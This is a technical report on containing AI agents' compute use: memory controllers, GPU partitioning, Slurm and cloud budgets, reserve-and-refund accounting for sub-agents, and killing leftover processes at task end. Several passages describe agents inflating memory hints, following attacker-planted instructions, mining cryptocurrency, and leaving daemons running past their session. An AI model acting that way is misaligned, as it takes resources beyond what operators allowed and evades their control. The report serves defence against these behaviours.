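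The controller makes these decisions with eBPF programs, small programs that run inside the kernel. Zheng and colleagues argue that a monitoring program outside the kernel would take tens of milliseconds to react, by which time a burst may be over. Their measurements only partly support this argument. Bursts lasted one to two seconds, and memory grew by at most about 3 GB per second, or 150 MB in 50 ms. An ordinary memory.high threshold with some room above it could absorb that much growth while an outside program responds.

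The design also replaces the kernel's normal processor scheduler with a custom one. This could weaken an existing processor cap, because cpu.max works under a custom scheduler only if that scheduler supports it. An operator who adopts the design should check that a two-core cap still holds.

The controller also exchanges information with the agent. Before a tool call, the agent can declare whether it expects high or low memory use, and the wrapper sets the call's memory.high threshold to match. If the kernel kills the command or slows it too much, the wrapper adds a plain-language message to the error output. The message can give the peak memory and suggest a smaller job, such as running one test file instead of the whole suite.

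### What the replay tested

Zheng and colleagues tested the controller by replaying recorded memory use at 50 times its original speed. They ran three replays at once on a machine with 16 GB of memory, one at high priority and two at low priority. At their peaks, the three needed about 1,233 MB in total.

In the first test, the three replays had only 1,100 MB of memory to share. Without the controller, the kernel killed one of the low-priority replays. With the controller, all three finished, and the high-priority replay took 2.8% longer. The controller did this by delaying the low-priority replays' memory requests 239 times.

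The second test provided 1,300 MB of memory and measured how long the high-priority process waited for it. The 95th percentile (P95) waiting time, which 95% of requests did not exceed, fell 29%, from 70.97 ms to 50.14 ms.

These tests were small. The change from 66% to 100% survival is the difference between two surviving processes and three, and both low-priority replays used the same recording. The tests compared the controller with a setup that had no isolation between processes, so they don't show that the controller works better than well-chosen standard settings. The kernel also needed experimental patches that were still under review when the paper came out.

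Slowing the low-priority processes worked in the first test because the shortage was only about 130 MB and they could wait for memory. It would not help if a single test needed more memory than the machine has. Unlike a replay, which has no deadlines, a real test might fail if the kernel delays it for too long. The replay also ran at 50 times normal speed, so a one-second burst lasted only 20 ms, and the measured waiting times may not apply to agents at normal speed.

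No live agent took part, which is the biggest gap. A recording can't declare what it needs, read an error message or choose a smaller test. The replays therefore support the idea that slowing processes can prevent some kills, but provide no evidence about how the agent and the controller exchange information.

### Can the controller trust an agent's hints?

The hints in *AgentCgroup* are advisory. If an agent asks for too little memory, the command slows down or fails, and the error message lets the agent correct its estimate. Asking for too much has no such consequence. After a few failures, an agent may learn to ask for a lot of memory every time, which would turn the separate limits back into one loose limit.

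Even a well-behaved agent may misjudge how much memory a command needs. It can probably tell that a full test suite needs more than a Git command, but it may be unable to know that a particular suite will need 4 GB. An operator could check the agent's estimates against the wrapper's records of peak memory.

An agent may give false hints if it misuses resources or follows instructions that an attacker has planted. Sharma and Shah's principle is that fixed rules must approve whatever a model proposes, so a hint may set a memory threshold below a fixed ceiling but must never raise the ceiling. Control groups support this well because the cap on the agent's overall group applies regardless of the hint. A false hint can then get the agent no more memory than the operator already allowed.

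The operator can also discourage exaggerated hints. For example, the supervisor could let each agent run only one high-memory command at a time. An agent that labels every command as high-memory would then have to run its commands one after another.

Memory hints do little to reveal mining, though. If a miner needs little memory, its recorded peak memory use will match a low hint even while it uses all the processor time that cpu.max allows.

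## Limits on GPU access and total compute budgets

A sandbox limited to two CPU cores may still give its programs unlimited use of a GPU. Control groups have no setting for GPU time equivalent to cpu.max, so operators mostly control GPUs by deciding which programs can access one. They also set budgets in GPU-hours or money to limit total use. The evidence on GPU sharing comes from ordinary computing jobs, but a few researchers have tested budgets on agents.

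### What Linux can limit on a GPU

The Linux kernel divides processor time among programs by switching between them many times a second. It can't divide GPU time this way, because programs send their GPU work to a driver, and the driver and the GPU control what runs next. Capping processor time doesn't help much either, since a program needs little of it to keep a GPU busy for hours. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware GPU Scheduler for Multi-Tenant MIG-based Clouds* (2025) notes that programs can readily share processors, memory and storage, but sharing GPUs requires special techniques.

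Programs reach a GPU through device files, and Heo describes how Linux can block access to these for a control group. The operator attaches a small program to the group, and the kernel runs it whenever a process in the group tries to open or create a device file. If the program returns zero, the attempt fails with a permission error. Because the check also covers creating device files, an agent with root access in its container can't get around it by making its own. The check can only allow or deny access to the whole device, so it can't limit an agent to a quarter of a GPU.

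The kernel can also cap GPU memory through a newer controller called dmem. According to *History log of /linux/Documentation/core-api/cgroup.rst*, developers merged it into the kernel's graphics branch in January 2025. The setting dmem.max works like memory.max, but for a region of a device's own memory. Heo's example uses Intel's driver and allows a group 1 GiB on a graphics card with about 8 GiB. The controller can only limit memory that a driver reports to it, so an operator with other cards should test that the limit takes effect.

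A memory cap doesn't limit computation, because a program that fits in 1 GiB can still keep all of the GPU's processing units busy. In May 2026, the Linux kernel documentation listed controllers for processor time, memory, process count, device access and device memory, but none for GPU time.

### Whole devices, partitions and shared access

The simplest way to give a task a GPU is to give it the whole device. No other program can slow down or crash the task, but the GPU sits idle whenever the task isn't using it. If an agent's tools run for less than a quarter of the task time, as in Zheng and colleagues' study, a GPU held for the whole session is idle for at least three quarters of it.

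NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one GPU in hardware into separate parts called instances. An A100, a data-centre GPU released in 2020, can have up to seven instances, as *Flex-MIG* (2025) describes. According to NVIDIA, each instance has its own processing units and its own path through the memory system, so saturating the memory of one instance doesn't slow down the others. A program in a one-seventh instance can't use the rest of the GPU, even when it is idle.

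The instances on a GPU aren't completely separate. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) cites a study which found that they still share one cache, used for looking up memory addresses, so programs on different instances can slow each other down a little.

MIG's larger drawback is its rigid sizes. The smallest share of an A100 is one of its seven processing clusters, as *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) explains, and an operator can resize an instance only while it is idle. Some free space may also be unusable because the hardware accepts each size only in certain positions. MIG suits small and medium jobs but doesn't help with a training run that fills a whole GPU or needs several.

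NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several programs on a GPU at the same time. Normally each program keeps its GPU state in a separate context created by CUDA, NVIDIA's system for GPU programming. MPS combines the programs in a shared context and runs each on a portion of the processing units. This leaves less of the GPU idle, but the programs share its memory system.

If one program sharing a GPU through NVIDIA MPS causes a fatal fault, such as an illegal memory access, the others running at that moment fail too. For this reason, *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) describes MPS as unsuitable for sharing between users. An agent that writes and debugs GPU code will probably cause several such faults in an afternoon. An operator could keep backup copies of the other programs ready, but *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience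 in NVIDIA MPS* (2026) notes that backups can double the GPU resources used, which defeats the purpose of sharing.

Without MIG or MPS, a GPU uses time slicing, alternating between programs that each have their own context. Two busy programs each get roughly half the time, and a program on its own gets all of it, so time slicing, like cpu.weight, doesn't cap total use. Time slicing alone also doesn't reserve memory, so one program can fill the GPU's memory and cause the next to fail. NVIDIA sells a virtual-GPU product that adds separate memory allowances to time slicing. It supports up to ten virtual GPUs on an A100, compared with seven MIG instances, but the virtual GPUs take turns on the same processing units.

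| Method | What it separates | What programs still share | Does it cap an agent's GPU use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No GPU in the sandbox | Everything on the GPU | Nothing on the GPU | Yes, at zero |
| Whole device | Computation, memory and faults | The host machine | Only by the number of devices |
| MIG | Processing units, memory and faults | An address cache | Yes, at the size of the instance |
| MPS | A portion of the processing units | Memory system, context and fatal faults | Partly |
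| Time slicing | Contexts | Processing units, in turns, and memory capacity | No |

For agents that work for different people, only whole devices and MIG provide enough separation. MPS better suits several processes of the same task, where a crash affects only one owner.

### Coding tasks without a GPU

Many coding agents don't need these methods, because their models usually run on remote GPUs and the commands in the sandbox, such as package installations and tests, mostly use CPUs.

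In their list of uses for Alibaba's sandboxes, Piao and colleagues mention processor and memory limits for coding agents and a memory limit for data analysis. They mention GPU quotas only for environments where agents learn to play video games.

Withholding the GPU from an agent blocks cryptocurrency mining like that reported on the ROME servers. For a virtual machine, the operator only has to leave the GPU unattached. For a container, the operator leaves out the GPU's device files and uses the device controller to deny access.

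Some coding tasks need a GPU, such as fixing a program that runs on GPUs or checking that a training script works. Without one, a test suite may skip the relevant tests and report success, so the agent may treat untested code as working. Other programs switch to the CPU and run many times more slowly.

For these tasks, the agent can edit code in a sandbox without a GPU and submit the GPU work to a cluster as a job. The scheduler then records how many GPUs the job requested and how long it held them, and can reject a job that exceeds the agent's budget. A five-minute test also doesn't occupy a GPU for a session of several hours. The disadvantage is that jobs may have to wait for a free GPU, which can slow the agent down if it needs twenty short tests to find a bug.

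### GPU-hour budgets in Slurm

Even an agent limited to one seventh of a GPU uses about 103 GPU-hours a month if it runs day and night, so an operator who restricts nothing else still needs to set a total compute budget.

SchedMD's *Resource Limits* describes two Slurm settings that can limit an account's GPU use. GrpTRES caps the number of GPUs that the account's jobs can hold at once, and further jobs wait. GrpTRESMins caps the total GPU-minutes that the account's past, present and future jobs can use, so a budget of 100 GPU-hours is entered as 6,000. When the account reaches that limit, Slurm kills its running GPU jobs and starts no new ones.

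Slurm doesn't enforce these limits until an administrator turns enforcement on. Even then, a limit on a particular GPU model fails if the user requests a GPU without naming the model. In SchedMD's example, a user limited to one Tesla GPU can still get two this way. An agent could exceed the limit by accident if it left out the model name.

Recorded use also decays over time, so the budget works more like a rate limit. With a half-life of one week, 100 GPU-hours of recorded use count as 50 after a week without jobs. An agent that stays just under a budget of 100 GPU-hours can keep using about 69 every week (100 × ln 2). This is sensible for sharing a cluster fairly among researchers, but a task that should never use more than 100 GPU-hours in total needs a budget without decay, which Slurm offers through its NoDecay flag.

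University compute budgets for research groups are usually too large to stop one agent's mistake early. The University of Pittsburgh's *Job Limits & QoS* puts each group's budget at 300,000 GPU card-hours a year, enough to run 34 GPUs continuously. A single command there can submit an array of about a thousand GPU tasks. An option limits how many run at once, but an agent can leave it out. The agent needs its own account under the group's, with a much smaller budget.

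Budgets in GPU-hours also have to account for other resources. If a job uses one GPU but most of a machine's memory, nobody else can use the machine's remaining GPUs. According to the University of Delaware's *Job Accounting on DARWIN*, the university's cluster therefore charges a job for two GPUs if it requests one GPU and more than a quarter of the memory on a four-GPU machine. The US supercomputing centre NCSA charges by the same principle, according to its *Job Accounting*.

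A compute budget limits only the work the scheduler charges to it. Delaware lets users run jobs on idle machines without charging their allocation, even after they have used it all, although jobs that are charged can interrupt them. This makes good use of spare hardware, but an agent with access to those machines has no limit on its total compute there unless the operator sets a separate cap or blocks that access.

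### Kubernetes, cloud accounts and late alerts

Many companies run containers on clusters with Kubernetes, which divides a cluster into namespaces, for example one for each team. An administrator can cap the total number of GPUs that the containers in a namespace request. Kubernetes rejects new containers that would exceed this quota, while an add-on called Kueue can hold whole jobs in a queue until there is room. In both cases, the quota limits the GPUs in use at one moment, so a namespace with a quota of eight can still use 192 GPU-hours every day.

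Cloud providers also cap how many machines an account can run at once, often separately for each region. An agent with the account's credentials may reach the cap in one region and start more machines in another. An operator who needs GPUs in only one region should block the account's access to the others.

None of these quotas limits total spending. Cloud providers offer spending budgets, but by default these usually send an alert and leave the machines running. The alert depends on billing data, which may arrive hours after the use. If an agent starts 100 GPUs at $3 an hour each and the data arrive eight hours late, the account will spend another $2,400 after crossing a $500 alert threshold before anyone receives the alert. An operator can often attach an automatic shutdown to the alert, but it has to wait for the same data.

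The scheduler records GPU-hours itself, so they are available sooner than exact costs. AWS Labs, which publishes open-source tools for Amazon's cloud, explains how to convert Slurm's GPU-hours into dollars using the prices in an account's billing report. This gives an accurate cost after the job has run. A supervisor deciding whether a job may start can use an approximate price instead.

Even late alerts are useful against slow losses. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) recounts a reported case in which two of the four agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The system had no budget or cost monitoring, and the bill for model use came to $47,000. If the spending was steady, that was about $4,300 a day, so an alert that arrived a day late could have prevented most of the loss.

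### Reserve and refund

A supervisor can avoid the delay by reserving a job's maximum GPU-hours before the job starts. A job that requests *g* GPUs for at most *h* hours can start only if the balance is at least *g* × *h* GPU-hours. The supervisor subtracts that amount immediately. If the job ends after *t* hours, the supervisor returns the unused *g* × (*h* − *t*) GPU-hours.

Suppose an agent has 100 GPU-hours and wants to start three training runs. Each requests 8 GPUs for 6 hours, or 48 GPU-hours. The first two can start, which leaves 4 GPU-hours, so the third has to wait. The first two runs end after two hours.

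| Event | Used by finished runs | Reserved | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the task | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| First run starts | 0 | 48 | 52 |
| Second run starts; third waits | 0 | 96 | 4 |
| First run ends after 2 hours, refund of 32 | 16 | 48 | 36 |
| Second run ends after 2 hours, refund of 32 | 32 | 0 | 68 |
| Third run starts | 32 | 48 | 20 |

The first refund isn't enough for the third run, because 36 is less than 48. Each row adds up to 100, so the agent can't exceed its budget even if every run uses its full six hours. If the supervisor had checked only the hours already used, all three runs could have started together and used up to 144.

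Computing clusters have used this method for years. In the strict mode of Adaptive Computing's accounting program Moab, when a job requests 12 processors for ten minutes, Moab places a hold of two processor-hours on the user's funds. When the job ends, Moab removes the hold and charges for the actual use. A faster mode skips the hold and blocks the account only after a job pushes its balance below zero.

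Slurm's "safe" option starts a job only if the remaining budget allows it to finish, so the job doesn't run for five hours and then stop unfinished at the budget limit. The Open Brain Institute, which runs brain simulations for researchers, reserves the estimated cost before each run. Its computing services also send regular signals during long jobs, and its accounting service can send a request to stop the job.

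A GPU reservation is only as reliable as its time limit. Slurm can stop a job after six hours, so a job with 8 GPUs can use at most 48 GPU-hours. If the agent's own script had to stop the job, the job could run past its reservation.

Under this method, requesting extra time as a precaution also ties up budget that other runs could use. In the example, each of the first two runs reserved three times what it used. If all three runs had requested three hours each, they would have needed 72 GPU-hours in total and could have started at once. But a job that requests too little time can end before it finishes its work, and the University of Delaware still charges for the time.

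Resource use is harder to cap for calls to a language model. Ye and Tan point out that software usually learns how many tokens a call used only after the call ends. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it, because the monitor could only block calls that hadn't started.

A supervisor can reserve the estimated cost of each call, but a safe estimate may be far too high. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested a simple estimator that reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5 times. A more exact method brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added one to two seconds to each call. For reasoning models, the estimate may instead be too low, because providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens that the limit on visible output doesn't cover.

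### Why sub-agents need a share of the parent's budget

An agent can often start other agents and give them parts of its task. If each of them receives a new budget of the same size, the original limit does little to restrict total compute use. Suppose an agent with 100 GPU-hours starts three sub-agents, and each of those starts three more. The thirteen agents could then use 1,300 GPU-hours between them.

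Subtracting each sub-agent's budget from its parent's prevents delegation from increasing the total. A parent with 100 GPU-hours might give 30 to each of three sub-agents and keep 10. Each sub-agent can divide its 30 in the same way, but the total remains 100. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves this by working up from the bottom of the tree. An agent without sub-agents can't exceed its own budget. Its parent's use, plus everything the parent gave away, can't exceed the parent's budget, and the same is true at each level above. Retries have to come out of the same budget, or an agent could get more compute by failing repeatedly.

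A simpler rule requires only that a sub-agent's limit be lower than its parent's. *Bounded Agents* (2026) includes this rule in a wider design in which the infrastructure sets a ceiling on compute cost at the start of a session and the agent can't negotiate it. Lower ceilings alone don't keep total use within the parent's limit, because a parent with 100 GPU-hours could give two sub-agents a ceiling of 60 each, and together they could use 120. The infrastructure must also keep a running total for the whole tree of agents.

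That total can be wrong when several sub-agents start work at the same moment. Suppose $10 remains and two sub-agents each plan a $6 call. If both check the balance before either call is charged, both calls go ahead and the budget is overdrawn by $2. Khan found this kind of race in 11 of the cases in a catalogue of agent budget overruns, which includes 63 confirmed incidents from public GitHub reports. Because Khan searched for overruns, the catalogue can't show how common they are, but it does show that they happen in many frameworks.

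To prevent the race, the supervisor has to check and reduce the balance in one step that no other request can interrupt. In Khan's experiment, a careless version of the program exceeded its budget in all 30 trials, while three correct versions never did. One correct version was an ordinary counter with a lock. Another used Khan's library for the Rust programming language, which is useful mainly when programmers forget locks, because the compiler rejects a program that tries to spend the same budget twice.

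Ye and Tan tested shared budgets with three agents that researched, analysed and reported on 50 topics. The budgets allocated to the agents never added up to more than the total, but in one trial an agent spent 16,000 tokens more than its share. A coordinator should keep some of the budget in reserve for such overruns, and Ye and Tan suggest 10% to 15%.

Refunds can also go wrong when a connection fails. Zhu and Wang (2026) give an example in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, in which workers A and B have a budget of two payments, one each. B makes its payment. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost. The controller assumes that A has failed and refunds its share, which B then spends. A's payment still goes through, so the workers have made three payments.

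The same mistake could happen with the three training runs. Suppose the supervisor loses contact with the first two after two hours, assumes they have ended, and refunds 32 GPU-hours for each. The balance rises to 68 and the third run starts. If the first two are still running, the agent may use 144 GPU-hours in total. A supervisor should therefore give a refund only when the scheduler confirms that the job has ended, and should keep the reservation in place until then. If no confirmation arrives, Zhu and Wang would write off the reserved amount.

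Zhu and Wang also show that agents can't safely draw on the same remaining budget if they can't communicate. Each agent needs its own share in advance, even though one may run out while another has plenty left. Zhu and Wang tested their method with formal models and with two database processes that they crashed on purpose, but not in a working agent service.

### When one agent uses up a shared quota

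A shared compute budget limits total spending, but one user's job can still block everyone else's. If a group has 100 GPU-hours and an agent requests 8 GPUs for 12 hours, the request reserves 96 of them. Even if the job needs only 20 minutes, nobody else in the group can start a job larger than 4 GPU-hours until it ends. The University of Delaware warns its users that setting a time limit of two days instead of two hours can block the rest of a project's jobs.

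On Delaware's cluster, a job that requests more than the remaining balance fails instead of waiting. A sample log in the cluster's documentation shows eight of these failures within three seconds, each for a job that requested 128 units when only about 61 were left. An agent that resubmits failed jobs could produce thousands of these entries, so the error message should state that the budget is too low and that retrying won't help.

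Under its ordinary budget setting, Slurm kills all of a group's running GPU jobs when the group reaches its limit in GPU-minutes, including the jobs of people who used very little. A runaway agent could therefore end another member's training run. The "safe" option prevents this by refusing to start jobs that the budget can't cover, although that member's next job may still have to wait.

A separate limit for each agent helps with both problems. The operator can cap how many GPUs an agent holds at once, how much GPU time it uses in total, and how much GPU time it can reserve for running jobs. Slurm's GrpTRESRunMins setting enforces the third cap by counting the time limits of running jobs. With that cap set to 50 GPU-hours, the agent in the example couldn't reserve 96.

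As with memory caps, the limits on individual agents may add up to more than the group's budget. If ten agents with a limit of 20 GPU-hours each share a budget of 100, there may be no GPU time left for an agent that starts late. A limit of 10 each guarantees every agent its share, but some of the budget will probably go unused. For urgent work, the operator can reserve a guaranteed share and let the other agents compete for the rest.

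If an agent is clearly out of control, lowering its budget may not stop it. SchedMD notes that Slurm doesn't cancel running jobs when an administrator lowers a limit. Deleting the agent's entry in the accounting database does cancel all its running and waiting jobs at once. This is another reason to give an agent its own entry, since deleting an entry shared with its owner would also cancel the owner's jobs.

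## Stopping every process when a task ends

Deleting an agent's entry in Slurm's database cancels its cluster jobs, but a server that the agent started in its own sandbox keeps running. To stop everything, the supervisor has to detect when the task is over and identify which processes belong to it. Linux and Windows can both track a task's processes, although many tools still use older methods that miss some. The operator has to define when the task ends, because the operating system has no record of what the processes are for.

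### When is a task over?

The earliest sensible time to stop everything is when the agent gives its final answer. This suits runs that nobody is watching, such as an overnight batch of bug fixes, but it can be too early in a conversation. For example, if a developer asks to see a new web page, the agent might start a server and reply with the address, and the supervisor would then kill the server before the developer could open the link. An agent stuck in a loop may never give a final answer, in which case this rule would never stop its processes.

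If the task ends only when the user closes the session, the server stays available until then. But people leave sessions open, so a server that someone needed for five minutes on Friday may run until Monday. Computer logins have the same problem. On most Linux systems, a program called systemd manages services and logins. According to its manual page *logind.conf(5)*, it can stop login sessions that have been idle for a set time, but it doesn't do so by default.

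A timeout works even if the agent gets stuck and the user forgets about it. But it may interrupt useful work, so it's better as a backstop than as the normal way to end a task.

If the harness crashes, the agent gives no final answer and nobody closes the session, so the supervisor has to watch the harness process itself. It may be worth restarting the harness before stopping its tools, since a long build could still finish and the new harness could collect the result.

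A lost connection is the most ambiguous event, because the system can't distinguish a user whose laptop is asleep from one who has left for good. By default, systemd allows for users who return quickly by keeping their service manager running for ten seconds after the last logout, which makes logging back in faster. An agent's user may need half an hour to reconnect.

An operator can combine these events. For example, a task might end when the user closes the session, 15 minutes after a final answer if there is no new request, after 30 minutes without a connection, or after eight hours, whichever comes first. The supervisor, not the agent, should track these times.

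An agent can be idle before its task is finished. Sharma and Shah give agents separate states for awaiting events, being suspended and being terminated. An agent waiting for a person to approve a change uses almost no processor time, so a supervisor that checked only activity would stop it before it finished.

### Why killing the parent leaves children running

Suppose the harness runs a test command that starts four processes, shown here with their process IDs:

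```
harness (40)
└─ shell (100)
   └─ test runner (101)
      ├─ database (102)
      └─ worker (103)
```

When the tests take too long, the harness kills process 100, the shell. The test runner keeps running, because a signal to one process doesn't affect its children. It is now an orphan, and orphans normally get the first process of the system or container (process ID 1) as their new parent, according to *pid_namespaces(7)*. The database and the worker are still the test runner's children and keep running too.

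The harness could instead list all the shell's descendants and kill each one, but the list may be incomplete. A process may start another child just after the harness reads the list, and orphans no longer appear under the shell. The kernel also reuses process IDs, so a harness that relies on an old list may kill an unrelated program.

Closing a terminal doesn't reliably stop the programs running in it. Linux can send them a hangup signal, SIGHUP, but programs can ignore it, and the nohup command makes them do so. A harness that runs commands without a terminal doesn't trigger this signal.

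Many servers also detach deliberately. In the traditional procedure in *daemon(7)*, the program creates a child. The child calls setsid, which puts it in a new session with no terminal, and then creates a child of its own. The first child exits, which orphans the second, and process 1 becomes the second child's parent. The second child is the daemon, and because it doesn't lead its session, it can't acquire a terminal again by accident.

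If the database in the example starts this way, process 102 might create process 104, which creates 105 and exits. Process 105 is then the database, and its chain of parent processes no longer leads back to the shell. This is normal for a server, and the agent may not detect it.

### Ways to catch all the descendants

| Method | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Process group | Ordinary children of a command | Daemons that have detached |
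| PID namespace | Every process in the namespace | Processes that an outside service started |
| cgroup.kill | Every process in the control group and its subgroups | Processes that someone moved out, or that an outside service started |
| systemd's default kill mode | Every process in the service's control group | Processes in another service |
| Windows job object | Every process in the job | Processes with permission to leave the job |
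| Deleting the container | Its processes and its own files | Mounted folders and work elsewhere |
| Deleting the virtual machine | Its processes and its kernel | Separate disks and other machines |
| Slurm with control groups | The job's processes on each machine | Some processes started through a direct login |

A process group is a set of processes that can receive a signal together. According to Arch Linux's *kill(2)* manual page, a program signals a whole group by giving the group's ID as a negative number. If the harness puts the shell in a new group, that group has ID 100 and normally includes the test runner, database and worker.

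If the database detaches, a signal to group 100 does not reach it, because setsid also creates a new process group. The process that calls setsid is at first the new group's only member, according to *setsid(2)*. In the example, the new group has ID 104 and includes process 105. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* signals a group in the same way, so it could miss such a daemon too.

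Containers usually have a PID namespace, which gives their processes a separate set of process IDs. The first process in the namespace gets ID 1. When it ends, the kernel kills every other process in the namespace and prevents new ones from starting there. This includes daemons that have detached, because a process can't move to another PID namespace after it has started.

Programs inside the namespace can't accidentally kill process 1, even with administrator rights, because process 1 receives only the signals it has a handler for. The same restriction applies to an exit request from outside, though a forced kill from outside always works. If the container's first process has no handler for the usual exit request, the request has no effect and the supervisor waits through the whole grace period.

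A PID namespace is an all-or-nothing tool. If the harness runs inside it, killing process 1 also kills the harness.

**cgroup.kill.** A supervisor can stop one command and leave the harness running if the two are in different control groups, as in Zheng and colleagues' controller. When the supervisor writes "1" to a group's cgroup.kill file, the kernel kills every process in the group and its subgroups, including a daemon that has detached. Heo notes that this also works correctly while processes are creating children or being moved between groups.

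The kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed this file in April 2021. On an older kernel, a supervisor can freeze the group so its processes can't create more, then kill them one by one. A kill signal still works on frozen processes.

systemd can use the same control groups as cgroup.kill, but it gives programs time to save their work before killing them. According to *systemd.kill(5)*, it by default sends every process in the service's group SIGTERM, a request to exit, and then SIGCONT, which wakes suspended processes so that they can exit too. If any remain after a set time, systemd sends SIGKILL, which a program can't catch or ignore.

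The "mixed" mode sends the request only to the main process and kills the rest when that process exits or the time runs out. This would suit a harness programmed to stop its tools in the right order. The "process" mode kills only the main process, and "none" kills nothing. The manual advises against both because processes can keep using resources while systemd lists the service as stopped.

A job object is the closest Windows equivalent of a control group. Child processes join their parent's job by default, and a supervisor can end the whole job with one call. The supervisor can also set the job to end when no program holds a reference to it any longer. If only the supervisor holds one, the task also stops if the supervisor crashes. A process can leave the job if the job's settings permit it. A process that the agent starts through the Windows task scheduler doesn't join the job, because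 the scheduler creates it.

A supervisor can stop all of a task's processes by deleting its sandbox. Deleting a container kills every process in its PID namespace and removes the files that belong only to the container. Folders mounted from the host remain, including any half-finished work in them. Deleting a virtual machine also discards its kernel, so the supervisor doesn't have to find individual processes. Separately attached disks may remain and continue to cost money.

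Slurm tracks a job's processes on each machine. Tracking by control group can find detached daemons, which tracking by process group or parent process can miss. When a job reaches its time limit, Slurm sends its processes a termination signal and kills any that remain, by default after 30 seconds.

An administrator can also have Slurm run a clean-up script, called an epilog, on each machine after a job to remove temporary files or look for leftover processes. The script shouldn't kill all of the user's processes, because the same user may have another job on that machine. If users can log in to a machine directly during a job, the administrator needs a module that adds those logins to the job's control group.

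All these methods apply to agents because the kernel treats an agent's database like any other. Little published data exists on how often agents start programs that detach, so it's hard to say how many processes a harness would leave running if it signaled only a process group.

### The 2016 dispute over logging out

Linux developers have already argued about whether to stop leftover processes by default. In May 2016, systemd version 230 began killing a user's remaining processes at logout. Earlier versions left them running unless an administrator enabled the KillUserProcesses setting.

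*KillUserProcesses=yes by default*, a proposal by the systemd developer Zbigniew Jędrzejewski-Szmek for the Linux distribution Fedora, argues for the change. Leftover processes used memory and processor time after people thought they had logged out. Some also held on to devices, so a leftover audio program could prevent the next user from playing sound. Others kept services running that would otherwise have stopped.

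The proposal acknowledged that the change broke a long Unix tradition of letting programs survive logout by detaching or ignoring SIGHUP. It argued that the tradition arose because older systems could not reliably find all the processes of a session. With control groups, systemd could find them even after they detached.

Administrators on Fedora's developer mailing list objected that they relied on processes continuing to run after logout. They often connected to a server, started an overnight job in a program such as screen or tmux, and logged out. These programs also keep work running when a connection drops. Under the new default, logging out would kill the job unless the user had started it with a special systemd command. One participant also relied on a background program that kept his login keys unlocked between sessions.

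Some participants wanted different defaults for different machines. One expected a desktop computer to stop everything at logout and a server to keep his tmux sessions running. Another agreed that cleaning up was the right default but wanted to wait until most software was ready for it. He had followed systemd's instructions for keeping a program running and hit a bug.

Paul Wouters wanted developers to fix the programs that failed to exit. In his view, "systemd is not capable of interpreting the user's intent." Jędrzejewski-Szmek replied that developers would never finish fixing such programs one by one, because another would always misbehave.

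Debian, another Linux distribution, turned the new default off on 29 May with *Re-disable logind's KillUserProcesses option by default* (Pitt, 2016). Fedora accepted the proposal for its next release, then postponed it. Fedora closed the proposal in February 2019 without implementing it, according to the tracking record, *KillUserProcesses=yes by default* (Kurik, 2016).

In January 2026, systemd's own manual still gave "yes" as the default for killing a user's processes at logout, while Arch Linux's *logind.conf(5)* gives "no" for that distribution. Leaving processes running has also caused problems. In Debian's *Bug#897221* (2018), a user reported that parts of the KDE desktop kept running after logout and were broken at the next login. A developer replied that most desktop environments rely on systemd to clean up after them.

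I think the case for killing processes by default is stronger for agents than it was for people in 2016. Agent sandboxes are new, so few users have years of habits and scripts that depend on processes left running. But models learned shell commands from people who did have those habits, so an agent may well start a server with nohup and expect it to keep running. The shell tool's description should therefore state what happens when a task ends and how to request an exception.

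Wouters's objection still applies to agents. The Fedora proposal addressed it by requiring an explicit step for any process that should keep running. That step creates a log entry, and an administrator can decide who may take it. For agents, the corresponding step is requesting a lease, which the supervisor can refuse or let expire.

The exception must require permission. The 2016 release let users turn on "lingering" for themselves without a password. Lingering lets a user's services keep running after logout and start again when the machine boots. In *Systemd Linger* (2026), a Linux administrator describes finding it turned on for a friend's account after the friend tested several language-model programs on the administrator's server. He presumes that an installation script turned it on without asking. An agent that runs such a script could get the same exception without deciding to.

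### A stop procedure

The following procedure combines these methods for a Linux sandbox whose supervisor runs outside it. It follows ordinary operating-system practice, but no test with agents shows that this exact sequence is best.

1. **Refuse new work.** The supervisor marks the task as ending. The harness stops accepting tool calls, and the supervisor rejects requests for new sandboxes, sub-agents and cluster jobs. It also cancels tool requests that are still in progress, as Sharma and Shah recommend. Without this step, the agent could start a new server while the supervisor stops the old one.

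2. **Ask the processes to exit.** The supervisor first saves a list of the processes in the task's control group. It then sends SIGTERM to all of them, since a signal to the shell alone would miss the database. If it has frozen the group, it has to unfreeze it, because a frozen program can't save its work.

3. **Wait for a fixed grace period.** The terminal harness waits five seconds. A participant in the Fedora discussion gives systemd's limit for user sessions as 90 seconds. A short wait is enough for most test runners, but a database with a lot of unsaved data may need longer. The supervisor can continue early if every process exits. The programs themselves must not be able to extend the period, or a stuck one could postpone its own end. With a two-core cap, a 30-second wait costs at most one core-minute.

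4. **Kill the group.** The supervisor lists the remaining processes and writes "1" to cgroup.kill.

5. **Confirm that the group is empty.** Each control group has a "populated" value, which is 1 while any live process remains in the group or its subgroups and 0 when none does. The kernel can notify the supervisor when the value changes. A successful write to cgroup.kill shows only that the kernel accepted the command, so the supervisor should wait for the 0.

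6. **Delete the sandbox.** The supervisor first copies out the results that the user needs. It does this after step 5 because a process that is still running could change a file during the copy. Deletion also removes any schedules stored inside the sandbox.

7. **Check that GPU memory is free.** The driver normally releases a program's GPU memory when the program exits. The supervisor compares the memory in use with the amount the GPU uses when idle. If there is much more, a process outside the group may still be using the GPU, or the driver may have failed. The supervisor should keep the GPU from other tasks until someone has found the cause.

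8. **Cancel remote jobs and credentials.** The supervisor cancels everything that carries the task's tag in the cluster and the cloud account, and revokes the task's keys. It needs its own credentials for this. The agent should lose permission to create remote work in step 1, but a program may need its other keys during the grace period to upload results.

9. **Record what was still running.** The record should give each leftover's command, age and resource use, and whether it exited when asked or had to be killed. The details come from the lists in steps 2 and 4, because they are gone once the processes are dead. The supervisor has to store them outside the sandbox.

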